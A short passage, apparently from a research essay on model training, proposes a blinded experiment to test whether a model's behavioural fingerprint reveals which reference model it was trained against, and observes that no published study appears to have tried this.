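An experiment could separate some of these explanations. A researcher could train a set of models that differ only in their reference model, as Liu and colleagues did, then hide which reference each one used and test whether any behavioural fingerprint could identify it. No published study appears to have tried this.
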